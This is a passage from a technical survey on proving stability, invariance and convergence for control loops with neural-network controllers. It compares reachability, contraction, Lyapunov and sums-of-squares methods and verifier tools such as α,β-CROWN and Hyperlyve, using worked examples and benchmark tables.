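Trained networks rarely satisfy b = 0, so Karg and Lucia alter them. They keep the hidden layers, which determine the regions, and change the last layer as little as needed for the network to match a linear-quadratic regulator near the equilibrium. This regulator is the linear feedback that minimises a quadratic penalty on states and inputs. In their simulations, the original and altered networks produce almost the same trajectories, but only the altered one brings the state all the way to the equilibrium.

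The paper's example has two state variables and a network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons, plus two layers that limit the input to ±1. The paper describes the plant as a double integrator (a mass with no spring or friction), but the printed matrix A is a rotation by one radian, which belongs to a frictionless oscillator sampled once per second. The proof applies to the printed matrices either way. Without control the state would circle forever, and with the regulator the eigenvalues have magnitude 0.43. The initial set is a ten-sided polygon whose sides are about 3 from the origin. The controlled system maps this polygon into itself in one step, which proves that the state and input limits hold for all time. After six steps the computed set lies inside Ω, whose sides are between 0.46 and 1.2 from the origin, which completes the proof of asymptotic stability.

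*Reachability analysis for piecewise affine systems with neural network-based controllers* (Teichrib and Schulze Darup, 2024) extends the approach to plants that follow different linear equations, with constant terms, in different regions. The method starts with the box of permitted states. It repeatedly computes the set reachable in one step and keeps only the permitted states, until the resulting set maps into itself. Further steps from this large invariant set produce more invariant sets, each inside the one before.

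Teichrib and Schulze Darup point out that if the initial set is invariant, the sets computed by repeating single steps are always invariant too. Analysing many steps at once usually gives tighter sets, but these need not be invariant and take longer to compute.

In the case study, the plant has two state variables and four regions. The controller has three layers of three neurons and was trained on 1,000 samples from a slower controller that plans by optimisation. The large invariant set covers 73% of the permitted box. After 81 steps, the computed set is [−0.25, 0.32] × [−0.33, 0.27], about a thousandth of that area. Its size is within 0.1% of the size at which the sequence stops shrinking. Every trajectory from the large set enters this small box and stays there. The sets do not determine how it moves inside the box or whether it converges to the origin.

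To prove asymptotic stability, Teichrib and Schulze Darup replace the network near the origin with a separate control law that has a quadratic Lyapunov function. This law applies inside a small ellipse that contains the final box. Their theorem therefore covers the network and the local law together. Karg and Lucia's proof is also for a repaired controller, and neither paper proves asymptotic stability for the network as trained.

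The computation can also find the initial set by working backwards from Ω. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) defines the backprojection set of a target as the states from which the network brings the loop into the target in one step. An inner approximation keeps only the states for which every successor allowed by the bounds lies in the target. Repeating this from Ω adds starting states from which convergence is certain. Rober and colleagues compute outer approximations to rule out collisions, and recommend inner ones for checking that a system reaches a goal.

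### Boxes that can only shrink

Finding an initial set that eventually maps into itself can take many guesses, and verification papers from 2023 still treated this as an open problem. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) write in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* that the guarantees of tools such as POLAR and JuliaReach "do not readily extend to infinite time", and that it is unclear how to adapt them to find invariant sets. The inclusion test is one way to check a candidate set with any of these tools, but finding the candidate is harder.

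Harapanahalli and colleagues use the embedding systems of the second section, which follow the lower corner x̲ and the upper corner x̄ of a box. Suppose that at some box

d/dt x̲ ≥ 0 and d/dt x̄ ≤ 0

in every coordinate. Then on each face of the box the plant's motion points inwards or along the face, and by a theorem of Nagumo no trajectory can leave. Proving invariance therefore takes one evaluation of the embedding system and no integration over time. If the bounds on each face are exact, the condition is also necessary, so a box that fails it is not invariant. For linear plants with ReLU networks, mixed-integer programming can compute such exact bounds.

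In the example with three equilibria, ẋ = 2 − 3 = −1 at x = 3 and ẋ = +1 at x = −3. Trajectories point inward at both ends, so two evaluations of the network are enough to prove that [−3, 3] is invariant. This result holds only for continuous feedback.

If the bounds never loosen when a box shrinks, the embedding system preserves the order between boxes. Its trajectory from a box that passes the test is then a nested family of invariant boxes, which converges to an equilibrium of the embedding system. The box at this equilibrium attracts every trajectory that starts in the first box. Running the embedding system backwards from the first box gives larger invariant boxes for as long as they pass the test. Numerical errors in these runs do not matter for invariance, because a single evaluation can check any box in the family.

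This proves stability if the boxes shrink to a single point. In the running example with k = 1.5, the upper corner follows d/dt x̄ = −0.5x̄, and the boxes shrink to the point 0. Each box is invariant and has 0 in its interior, so for any tolerance ε there is an invariant box within ε of 0. This proves Lyapunov stability as well as convergence. In the example with three equilibria, the boxes stop shrinking at [−2, 2], as the reachable sets did. Persistent disturbances also keep the boxes from shrinking to a point.

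In a mechanical system, a box that contains positive velocities cannot be invariant, however good the controller is. If p is a position and v its velocity, the face where p is largest includes states with positive v, and these states leave the box. Harapanahalli and colleagues therefore change coordinates to y = Tx and look for boxes in y, which are slanted boxes (parallelotopes) in x. They take T from the linearised loop at the equilibrium, so that the new axes follow the directions in which small deviations decay.

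The test case has two vehicles moving in a plane, with 8 state variables in total. The leader's network has two layers of 100 neurons and imitates a planner that drives to the origin while avoiding four round obstacles. The second vehicle follows the leader using a simple feedback rule, and small disturbances act on both. Verifying the first invariant parallelotope took 0.38 seconds, and verifying a family of 93 took 40.28 seconds.

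These sets are small compared with the task. The first keeps the leader's position within 0.06 of the equilibrium along each axis, while the obstacles begin about 3.4 from the origin. The result shows that the vehicles stay near the goal once they are there. Proving that they get there from the far side of an obstacle would take an ordinary reachability tool, whose computed set would have to end up inside the parallelotope. The equilibrium is also about 0.01 from the origin, so the sets converge to a point slightly off the intended one.

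A later paper, *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2024), makes the condition part of training. The method embeds the loop in a higher-dimensional system, where a box corresponds to a polytope in the original state space. A sign condition at a single point again implies that the polytope is invariant. Since this condition depends on the network's weights, the training algorithm can adjust the weights and the polytope together until the condition holds.

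### Contraction

A set that maps into itself may contain several equilibria, as the example showed. We can exclude this by also checking that trajectories approach one another. Let X₀ be closed, bounded and convex, with R̂(T) ⊆ X₀, and suppose there is a number c < 1 such that

‖φ(T, x) − φ(T, y)‖ ≤ c‖x − y‖ for all x and y in X₀.

After m rounds of T seconds, two trajectories are at most cᵐ times as far apart as they were at the start. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one state in X₀ returns to itself after T seconds, and every trajectory, observed once per round, converges to it. Under continuous feedback, this state is an equilibrium if it lies in the interior of X₀. If it were not an equilibrium, the states just after it on its trajectory would also be in X₀ and return to themselves after T seconds, contradicting uniqueness. The equilibrium is also Lyapunov stable, because trajectories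 can only separate by a limited factor within one round and every round brings them closer.

LRT-NG's stretching factor can serve as c if it is below 1, because on a convex set a bound on how much small differences grow also applies to large ones. The running example with k = 1.5 passes this test. In the example with three equilibria, differences near 0 grow by a factor of e ≈ 2.72 in the first second, so the test fails, as it should.

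Contraction proves that there is one equilibrium and that every trajectory that starts in X₀ converges to it. Its position depends on the trained network, so engineers still have to check that it is close enough to the state they wanted.

### Returning to any earlier set

The inclusion argument does not require trajectories to return to the initial set in particular. Any set that the analysis has already covered will do. In discrete time, let X₀, X₁, X₂, … be the computed sets after each step. If

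Xₖ ⊆ X₀ ∪ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₖ₋₁,

then the union on the right is invariant, because each set in it leads to the next and the last one leads back into the union. The initial set no longer has to contain the final states, which makes the test usable for tasks that start away from their target.

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) bases a safety verifier on this condition. The controllers are ReLU networks that choose one of a few actions at each step. The verifier computes new sets until the condition holds. It stops without a conclusion if any set touches an unsafe state, and it may also run forever.

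The shape of the sets largely determines whether the computation stops. In one task, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. Both positions increase without limit, so no bounded set of positions can be invariant. With boxes, the computed distance between the cars falls to zero and the proof fails. Octagons bound the distance, but they also bound the positions, so each new set is further down the road than all earlier ones. Bacci and colleagues used polyhedra that bound the distance and the relative speed but not the positions. These sets stay safe and eventually repeat.

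| Task | Networks proved safe within 300 s | Average step at which the sets repeat | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing, using boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Cruise control, exact observations | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, observations off by up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

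Seventeen of the runs in the third row produced neither a proof of safety nor a counterexample, so the row does not support Bacci and colleagues' conclusion that only a few controllers remain safe when observations are noisy.

In the competition, a high control frequency made the task harder because a fixed horizon of 10 seconds takes more steps when the steps are shorter. The cart-pole search for an invariant set had no fixed horizon and could stop as soon as the sets repeated. With steps of 0.001 seconds, this happened on average after 0.027 seconds of simulated time.

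These proofs establish safety but not convergence. In the cart-pole task, safe means the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright. The polyhedra bound only the pole's angle and angular velocity, so a verified controller could keep the pole up forever while the cart rolls away. Because the proofs apply to difference equations, they also do not cover the motion between time steps.

Fixing a finite number of sets in advance is one way to guarantee that the search stops. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divide the taxiing aircraft's states (its distance from the centre line and its heading error) into rectangular cells. For each cell, they fit a linear model to the network and add an error term that covers the difference. CORA then computes which cells the aircraft can occupy one time step later, and each possible move becomes an arrow in a graph. The linear model must remain valid for as long as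 it might be in use, so they also check that the reachable set stays within the area the model covers and enlarge that area if it does not.

There are finitely many cells, so following the arrows from the initial cells and collecting every new cell ends after finitely many rounds. The collected cells contain all future states. Following the arrows backwards from the unsafe cells finds every cell from which the aircraft might ever leave the runway, and the remaining cells are safe for all time. The method allows for continuous feedback. Its resolution is limited to the size of a cell, so it can show that trajectories end up in a certain group of cells but not that they converge to a point inside one.

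### A limit on every method

All these methods sometimes fail on safe loops. Better algorithms can reduce the number of failures but cannot eliminate them. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) ask whether any trajectory of a discrete-time loop from a given initial set ever enters a given target set, with no limit on the number of steps. They prove that no algorithm answers this correctly in every case.

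Since complicated plants make the question undecidable by themselves, Schilling and Zimmermann chose the simplest plant possible. It takes the network's output as its next state,

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)).

The question remains undecidable for ReLU networks with whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers of unbounded width, even if there is only one initial state and the target fixes the value of just one output. It is also undecidable for networks with a single hidden layer, but then the number of inputs and outputs has to be unbounded too.

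The proof makes the network simulate a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that stores two whole numbers. The machine's program consists of numbered lines, and each line adds one to a counter, subtracts one (leaving zero at zero), jumps to another line if a counter is zero, or stops. Such machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever stops. Schilling and Zimmermann store the current line number and the two counters in the three state variables, and build a network that executes one line each time the loop applies it.

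ReLUs are well suited to this. Subtracting one without going below zero is ReLU(c − 1). To find out whether the machine is at line ℓ, a network can compute z as the current line number minus ℓ and then

ReLU(z + 1) − 2ReLU(z) + ReLU(z − 1),

which is 1 if z = 0 and 0 for every other whole number. The target set consists of the states whose line number is that of the stop instruction. The loop reaches it exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm for the reachability question would also settle the question about programs.

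The theorem shows that the general problem is unsolvable even with a simple plant and a fixed number of layers. The construction relies on exact arithmetic and on counters that can grow without limit. Real controllers have finite precision and usually operate in a bounded region, so the theorem does not show that any particular aircraft or robot is impossible to verify.

For a broad class of plants, including those that switch between finitely many linear maps, an algorithm can still confirm that the target is reachable, but not that it is unreachable. The algorithm checks whether the loop can reach the target after 0 steps, 1 step, 2 steps and so on, so it eventually stops if the target is reachable and runs for ever if it isn't. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for all plants whose input-output relation a finite automaton can recognise from the binary digits of the numbers, including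 the trivial plant above.

A search can confirm every unsafe loop in this class in finite time. No search can do the same for every safe loop, because running the two searches in parallel would decide whether any given loop is safe, which is undecidable. So whatever kind of invariant set a verifier looks for, there are loops that are safe for all time but that it can never prove safe.

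## How is convergence proved when there is no randomness?

Lyapunov's method replaces the study of trajectories with inequalities that anyone can check one state at a time. Suppose the equilibrium is at 0 and the feedback is continuous, so that the closed loop is ẋ = f(x, N(x)). A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state such that

1. V(0) = 0,
2. V(x) > 0 for every other x,
3. V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x, N(x)) < 0 for every other x.

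The quantity V̇ is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory through x. Computing it takes only the plant's equation and the controller's output at x, so there is no need to compute the trajectory itself.

In the running example, V = x² gives

V̇ = 2x · (1 − k)x = 2(1 − k)x².

With k = 1.5, V̇ = −x², which is negative for every x except 0. This calculation covers every starting state and all future time. It also shows that V̇ is negative for k = 1.0001 and positive for k = 0.9999, two gains that a 20-second reachability run could hardly distinguish.

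### Why the conditions cover all future time

The proof of Lyapunov stability begins with any tolerance ε. On the sphere of radius ε around the equilibrium, V has a smallest value m, which is positive. Since V is continuous and zero at the equilibrium, it stays below m within some distance δ of the equilibrium. A trajectory that starts within δ starts with V below m, and V never rises along it, so it cannot reach the sphere, where V is at least m.

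If a trajectory stays in a closed and bounded region, V decreases along it but cannot drop below zero, so V approaches a limit c. If c were positive, the trajectory would stay where V ≥ c, which excludes a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. On the rest of the region, V̇ is at most −γ for some fixed γ > 0, so V would fall by at least γ every second and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So c = 0, and the state converges to the equilibrium.

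If V̇ is only known to be ≤ 0, the first half of the proof still holds but the second half fails. For example, the frictionless oscillator has V̇ = 0 everywhere for V = x₁² + x₂², and its trajectories circle forever. Textbooks differ on whether a Lyapunov function must strictly decrease. Markolf and Stursberg (2021), in *Stability Analysis for State Feedback Control Systems Established as Neural Networks*, require only V̇ ≤ 0 in their definition, but require strict decrease when they estimate a region of attraction. Readers therefore can't assume that convergence has been proved just because a paper calls V a Lyapunov function.

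Many verification papers use a stronger condition, V̇ ≤ −κV for some κ > 0. This implies V(t) ≤ e^(−κt)V(0), which guarantees a rate of convergence. The running example satisfies the condition with κ = 1.

### The same controller under sample-and-hold

For a sampled loop the third condition compares V at one reading with V at the next: V(x⁺) < V(x), where x⁺ is the state one control period later. In the running example with k = 1.5, suppose the controller holds its output for h seconds. The plant's solution with a constant input gives

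x⁺ = eʰx + (eʰ − 1)(−1.5x) = (1.5 − 0.5eʰ)x.

The loop converges when this factor lies strictly between −1 and 1, which means eʰ < 5, or h < ln 5 ≈ 1.61 seconds. With h = 0.1 the factor is 0.947. With h = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 it is zero, so the state reaches the equilibrium in one period. With h = 1.7 it is −1.24, so the state changes sign and grows in magnitude at every reading.

With the same network and plant, V = x² is a valid certificate for all periods below ln 5 and for none above. For a general gain k > 1, the limit is ln((k + 1)/(k − 1)). A gain of 10 makes the continuous loop converge much faster but limits the period to about 0.2 seconds.

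The condition on V̇ would be the wrong test here. If h is between ln 3 and ln 5, the state passes through zero before the next reading and V rises for the rest of the period, but V is still lower at each reading than at the one before. The difference also matters for trained networks, as the pendulum in the competition passed under one model of feedback and failed under the other.

### Which starting states a certificate covers

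Verifiers usually check the conditions on a bounded domain, most often a box. Even if V decreases everywhere in the box, some trajectories may leave through a face while V is still falling, and nobody has checked what happens outside. A standard example is a system that Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo introduced in 2011:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂.

Every trajectory converges to the origin, but one that starts at (10, 10), a corner of the box [−10, 10]², first moves outwards at a speed of 90. Its x₁ reaches e⁹ ≈ 8,100 before the trajectory comes back, so a check confined to the box cannot prove that it returns.

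The remedy is to claim convergence only for a sublevel set {x : V(x) ≤ c} that lies entirely inside the checked domain. A trajectory could leave this set only if V rose above c, which the decrease condition rules out. The set is therefore invariant, and the convergence proof applies to every trajectory that starts in it.

The sublevel set may touch the faces of the box if a further condition keeps trajectories inside. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the test for a discrete-time loop x⁺ = g(x) and a box B. V has to be zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and for every x in B

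- either V(x) ≥ ρ,
- or V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B.

Every trajectory that starts in the part of the box where V < ρ then converges. Under continuous feedback, the requirement is instead that the motion does not point out of the box at any point on a face where V < ρ.

Positivity away from the equilibrium matters as much as decrease. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, give the example x⁺ = 2x with

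V(x) = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5.

This function V is never negative, and for |x| ≤ ½ it falls by more than x² at each step, even though the system doubles its distance from zero each time. V falls because it has a local maximum at the equilibrium and the state moves away from that point. A trajectory that starts at 0.01 leaves the checked interval after six steps. Requiring V to have its minimum at zero would rule out this example, as would requiring the checked set to be invariant.

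### Starting from the linearised loop

The oldest way to find V looks only at the immediate surroundings of the equilibrium. Markolf and Stursberg apply it to networks with smooth activations. They adjust the biases of the output layer so that 0 is exactly an equilibrium, and compute the matrix

A = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂N/∂x) at x = 0

by differentiating the network layer by layer. If all eigenvalues of A have negative real parts, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. Solving the equation PA + AᵀP + Q = 0 for P, with any positive definite matrix Q, then gives the Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx. In the running example A is −0.5, and Q = 1 gives P = 1, which is V = x² again. (The formula works there only because the kinks of the two neurons cancel.)

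Interval arithmetic then determines how far V̇ stays negative as the state moves away from the equilibrium. The quadratic function does not reflect the controller's behavior farther out, so the region it certifies can be much smaller than the true region of attraction. The remaining methods search for better functions.

### Training a certificate

In a learner-verifier loop, V is a neural network. The learner trains it on sampled states, with a penalty wherever a condition fails. A verifier then searches the whole domain for states that still violate a condition, and the learner adds these counterexamples to the training data. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexamples remain. The proof rests only on this final check, so training doesn't have to guarantee anything.

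Yarbrough and colleagues use the penalty

V(0)² + mean of φ(−V(x)) + 1.5 · mean of φ(∇V(x) · f(x)),

where the means run over the samples and φ(z) = ln(1 + e^(8z))/8 is a smooth version of ReLU. Because φ is slightly positive even for negative z, states that barely satisfy a condition also contribute, and training pushes them further from violation. The first condition needs no luck, since the learner subtracts V(0) from the output bias after every update.

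Training states become difficult to choose in higher dimensions, because the region of attraction fills a tiny fraction of any box around it and random samples almost always miss it. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), by four of the tutorial's five authors, trains the controller and V together. It uses Zubov's theorem, which describes the exact region of attraction as a sublevel set of a particular function. The first stage approximates that function, uses gradient steps to pick informative samples, and enlarges the training domain as the estimated region grows. The second stage refines the result with counterexamples.

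### Sums of squares

Korda's method of 2022 needs no training, because it turns the search for V into a convex optimisation problem. It relies on the fact that polynomials can describe a ReLU exactly. The equation y = ReLU(z) holds if and only if

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

These conditions, written for every neuron, describe the whole controller. The vector λ collects the neurons' outputs. If the plant has polynomial dynamics in discrete time, the closed loop is described by polynomial equations and inequalities.

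The running example shows how such a list can prove something about the network. Write a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), so that the controller is u = −1.5(a − b). The equations a(a − x) = 0 and b(b + x) = 0 turn the square of a − b − x into

(a − b − x)² = −ab − (a − x)(b + x).

All four factors on the right are nonnegative, so the right-hand side is at most zero. The left-hand side is a square, so it is at least zero. Both sides are therefore zero, and a − b = x. The zonotopes in the second section lost this cancellation, but here it follows from algebra. With a control period of ln 2 seconds, the loop is then x⁺ = 2x + u = 0.5x, and V = 4x²/3 falls by exactly x² per step.

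Korda asks for a polynomial V that satisfies

V(x⁺, u⁺, λ⁺) − V(x, u, λ) ≤ −‖x‖² and V(x, u, λ) ≥ 0

for all values that the list allows. V may depend on the neurons' outputs, so as a function of x alone it can be a different polynomial in each region of the network. A polynomial is certainly nonnegative if it is a sum of squares, and it is a sum of squares exactly when it has the form β(x)ᵀWβ(x), where β lists monomials and W is a positive semidefinite matrix. Finding such matrices is a semidefinite program, for which good solvers exist. Detailleur and colleagues also let the program multiply inequalities together, as the hand calculation did with (a − x)(b + x).

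The proof of convergence is different from the classical one, and very short. Adding up the first inequality along a trajectory gives

‖x₀‖² + ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_K‖² ≤ V at the start − V at step K + 1 ≤ V at the start

for every K. An infinite sum of nonnegative terms can stay below a fixed number only if the terms tend to zero. V therefore does not have to be positive away from the equilibrium, as long as the inequalities hold for all states. In the example x⁺ = 2x they hold only near zero, and the sum breaks off when the trajectory leaves. Lyapunov stability follows as well, for continuous V and ReLU networks.

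Korda tested the method on random linear plants and ReLU networks without biases, using a quadratic V. The table gives solver times on a laptop for networks with one hidden layer. A dash means that just translating the problem for the solver took more than two hours.

| State variables | 10 neurons | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 s | 1.20 s | 3.85 s | 59.04 s |
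| 20 | 0.94 s | 10.95 s | 31.77 s | – |
| 30 | 1.38 s | 15.41 s | 59.42 s | – |
| 50 | 45.77 s | – | – | – |

Depth mattered less, and with 10 state variables, a network with 30 layers of 20 neurons took 16.2 seconds. The method certified every stable loop in the test and no unstable ones. But the plants were synthetic. Their random matrices were scaled to produce stable loops, and a change of coordinates then made the stability harder to see.

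If the program has no solution, the loop may still converge, because a polynomial of higher degree might work. However, Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved that their system has no global polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree, although every trajectory converges. On a closed and bounded set, Korda proved that if some twice-differentiable function satisfies V(x) ≥ ‖x‖² and falls by at least ‖x‖² per step, then a polynomial with the same properties exists.

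The hyperbolic tangent satisfies no polynomial equation, so the exact description does not work for it. Detailleur and colleagues propose training controllers with a similar function, cz/√(1 + (cz)²), which has an exact description. They also extend the method to recurrent networks and enlarge the certified region directly. Their algorithm starts from a small ellipse around the equilibrium and alternates between growing the region and changing its shape, while a separate constraint keeps the region invariant at every step.

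Both examples have two state variables. The first is a mass on a spring with a bounded control force, for which the program found a certificate of global stability. The plant model was an implicit approximation with steps of 0.05 seconds, so the proof applies to that approximation. In the second, the plant is unstable and the input is limited to ±1, so no controller can recover from |x₂| ≥ 2. A ReLU network with two layers of five neurons imitated a slower optimising controller, and seven rounds of the algorithm produced a region of attraction somewhat smaller than the set on which the original controller works.

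### Quadratic constraints

A cheaper description keeps only some quadratic inequalities that the activation satisfies. For y = tanh(z), one of them is

y(z − y) ≥ 0,

which means that y lies between 0 and z. Engineers call this a sector constraint. Combined with a quadratic V and a linear plant, such constraints lead to a small semidefinite program, but the resulting certificate must hold for every function in the sector and not only for tanh.

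Consider the loop ẋ = x − 1.5 tanh(x). The sector includes the function that always outputs 0, for which the loop would be ẋ = x, so no V can pass. The true loop isn't globally stable either, since tanh never exceeds 1 and the plant wins far from zero. But if we restrict attention to |x| ≤ 0.5, tanh(x) lies between 0.924x and x. Then V = x² satisfies

V̇ ≤ 2(1 − 1.5 · 0.924)x² ≈ −0.77x²,

which proves that all trajectories from [−0.5, 0.5] converge. The same calculation works up to |x| ≈ 1.29, which in this one-dimensional example is the true edge of the region of attraction. In larger networks the errors of many neurons add up. Detailleur and colleagues prefer exact polynomial descriptions for this reason: the engineer knows the activation function exactly, so there is no need to treat it as uncertain.

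### Splitting the domain with α,β-CROWN

The verifier α,β-CROWN works with almost any V, plant and controller, but V must be supplied to it. It extends the CROWN bounds of the second section from the controller to the whole expression in the Lyapunov condition. To prove F(x) > 0 on a box, it computes a linear function that never exceeds F there. If the minimum of this linear function on the box is positive, the inequality is proved for that box. Otherwise, α,β-CROWN splits the box in two, preferably along the side where the linear function varies most, and repeats the computation on each part. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

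The "either … or" form of the test in Li and colleagues allows a verifier that only handles boxes to check a curved sublevel set. A box is finished once one of the alternatives holds throughout it, so boxes where V ≥ ρ need no further work. For continuous feedback, the expression includes ∇V, so α,β-CROWN adds the chain-rule calculation of the gradient to the expression and bounds that too. Before computing any bounds, it searches for a counterexample by gradient descent on F from many starting points. If it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample before time runs out, it returns "unknown".

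The approach needs a great deal of splitting for complicated systems because V, the plant and the controller all add error to one combined bound.

### Enumerating the regions of a ReLU network

Hyperlyve, which Yarbrough and colleagues published in November 2026, removes one of these sources of error. It uses a ReLU network for V, which is an affine function on each of finitely many polyhedral regions. If Hyperlyve knows the regions, both conditions become simpler:

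- An affine function takes its minimum over a polyhedron at a corner, so V is positive away from zero if it is positive at every corner other than 0.
- The gradient of V is constant within a region, so only the closed loop f in ∇V · f still needs bounding, which Hyperlyve does by splitting the region and bounding each piece.

In the running example, V = |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has gradient 1 where x > 0 and −1 where x < 0. In both regions, V̇ = −0.5|x|.

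Hyperlyve finds the regions by starting in one, identifying the faces that bound it, and crossing each face by switching the responsible neuron from active to inactive or back. It does this layer by layer. Each first-layer region contains its own separate set of second-layer regions, so many processor cores can work without coordinating. Hyperlyve listed all 6.4 million regions of one network with 512 neurons and eight inputs in under 16 minutes.

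The next table gives the time in seconds to find and verify a certificate, with a limit of one hour. Fossil and LyZNet are earlier learner-verifier programs that check their candidates with the solver dReal. The last column gives the total time for both stages of the method based on Zubov's theorem, which uses α,β-CROWN. A dash marks a case that Yarbrough and colleagues did not attempt, either because LyZNet had already timed out on a smaller version or because the two-stage method cannot handle domains that are not centred on the equilibrium, such as the epidemic model's.

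| System | State variables | Hyperlyve | Fossil | LyZNet | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo, [−10, 10]² | 2 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 225 | 410 |
| Same, [−100, 100] × [−10, 10] | 2 | 19 | timeout | 175 | timeout |
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 11 | 703 | 318 | 595 |
| Lorenz system (stable parameters) | 3 | 43 | timeout | 251 | 425 |
| Two-link robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | 3,194 | timeout | timeout | error |
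| Epidemic on a network | 3 | 7.0 | 2.6 | 150 | – |
| Same | 4 | 6.3 | 3.1 | timeout | – |
| Same | 5 | 10.3 | 112 | – | – |
| Same | 7 | 13 | 642 (4 of 5 runs) | – | – |
| Same | 10 | 77 | timeout | – | – |

Only the pendulum and the arm have neural controllers. The pendulum's has two layers of 6 neurons and the arm's has four layers of 64. The arm came close to the time limit with only four state variables, so we can infer little about robots from the ten-dimensional system in the last row. The number of regions evidently didn't make the arm slow, since its V had 3,010 regions, while the Lorenz system had 10,868 and took 43 seconds. The arm's equations of motion, together with its controller, are harder to bound.

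Yarbrough and colleagues also gave finished certificates to α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the two best verifiers in the 2026 neural network verification competition. Hyperlyve confirmed the arm's certificate in 143 seconds on a 64-core processor. The other two ran for an hour on a graphics processor without producing an answer, and they also failed on the epidemic models with seven or more variables. Vibecheck was faster than Hyperlyve on the Lorenz system, taking 8.4 seconds compared with 11.7.

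The results have two restrictions. First, Hyperlyve's theory assumes that the closed loop is continuously differentiable, so V may be a ReLU network but the controller generally may not. Both neural controllers in the tests use the hyperbolic tangent. Second, the check proves convergence from the whole domain only if no trajectory leaves it. Yarbrough and colleagues state their result for the whole domain and count this as an advantage over methods that certify a region of attraction. The claim is sound for the epidemic model, because its trajectories stay in the box of infection levels between 0 and 1. But trajectories do leave the boxes of the Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo system, as shown above, and those of the pendulum and the arm, where a positive velocity at the upper limit of an angle carries the state out. For these systems, the check proves convergence only for sublevel sets of V that fit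 inside the box.

### The neighbourhood of the equilibrium

Several stability methods leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, as noted in the fourth section. V and V̇ both approach zero there, so even a small error in a numerical bound can make it impossible to verify that V decreases.

| Method | Decrease that it checks | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of squares (Korda; Detailleur and colleagues) | strict, by at least ‖x‖² per step | included, up to the solver's rounding error |
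| Quadratic constraints with V = xᵀPx | strict | included |
| Linearisation and interval arithmetic (Markolf and Stursberg) | strict | linearisation covers it, but the interval check can fail close to it |
| α,β-CROWN, discrete time (Li and colleagues) | strict, by κV per step | included in the theorem, but the code example allows a tolerance |
| α,β-CROWN, continuous time (Li and colleagues) | strict, V̇ ≤ −κV | leaves out a small sublevel set |
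| Hyperlyve (Yarbrough and colleagues) | weak in the definition, strict in the test | leaves out a cube reaching 0.000001 from 0 in each direction |

The continuous-time theorem of Li and colleagues requires V to decrease only where it lies between two levels c₁ < c₂. Every trajectory from the larger sublevel set then enters the smaller one in finite time and stays there. Because V̇ ≤ −κV between the two levels, this takes at most ln(c₂/c₁)/κ. Li and colleagues add that the smaller set is tiny in practice, so the theorem "essentially proves" convergence to the equilibrium.

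However, an unstable equilibrium can pass this test. In the loop from the fourth section with gain 0.99 and two extra neurons, trajectories move away from zero and settle at about ±0.1515. With V = x², the condition V̇ ≤ −0.1V holds for all |x| between 0.16 and 2, so the test correctly proves that trajectories end up within 0.16 of zero, but it cannot show that zero is unstable.

A tolerance has a similar effect. The discrete-time code example in the tutorial accepts V(g(x)) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 0.000001. Applying this inequality repeatedly guarantees only that V falls towards 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001 or below. If V is about x², that puts the state within roughly 0.003 of zero. The same arithmetic applies to bounded disturbances. If V would otherwise shrink by at least a fraction κ per step and each disturbance adds at most ν, trajectories that start in the sublevel set {V ≤ ρ} stay there as long as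 ν/κ ≤ ρ.

Hyperlyve's hole is much smaller than those of its competitors. Yarbrough and colleagues put the others at about 0.0001 for Fossil, 0.01 for LyZNet and, on a rescaled measure, 0.1 for the two-stage method. The piecewise affine V helps because it falls faster close to the equilibrium. In the running example, at a distance of 0.000001, V = |x| falls at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and V = x² at a rate of only 10⁻¹². Because the hole is left out, though, the computation alone proves only that trajectories get near the equilibrium, not that it is asymptotically stable.

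A local proof can close the gap, in the same way that it completed the reachability proofs of the previous section. If the closed loop is smooth enough that it differs from its linearisation Ax by at most L‖x‖², and P solves the equation above with Q equal to the identity, then V = xᵀPx satisfies

V̇ ≤ −‖x‖² + 2L‖P‖‖x‖³,

which is negative for 0 < ‖x‖ < 1/(2L‖P‖). It remains to check that the trained function's trajectories end up in a sublevel set of xᵀPx within this radius. The smaller the hole, the easier this is.

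Hyperlyve's test requires V̇ < 0 inside each region, which by continuity gives only V̇ ≤ 0 on the boundaries between regions. Yarbrough and colleagues argue that a trajectory with constant V would have to follow the edges of a polygon, which a smooth system cannot do because of the corners. This argument works in the plane but has a gap in three or more dimensions, where a smooth closed curve can lie within a single flat face. The gap does not affect the program, because its numerical bounds also hold on the boundary of each region. If they are negative, V strictly decreases there too.

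### Deciding stability and checking a certificate

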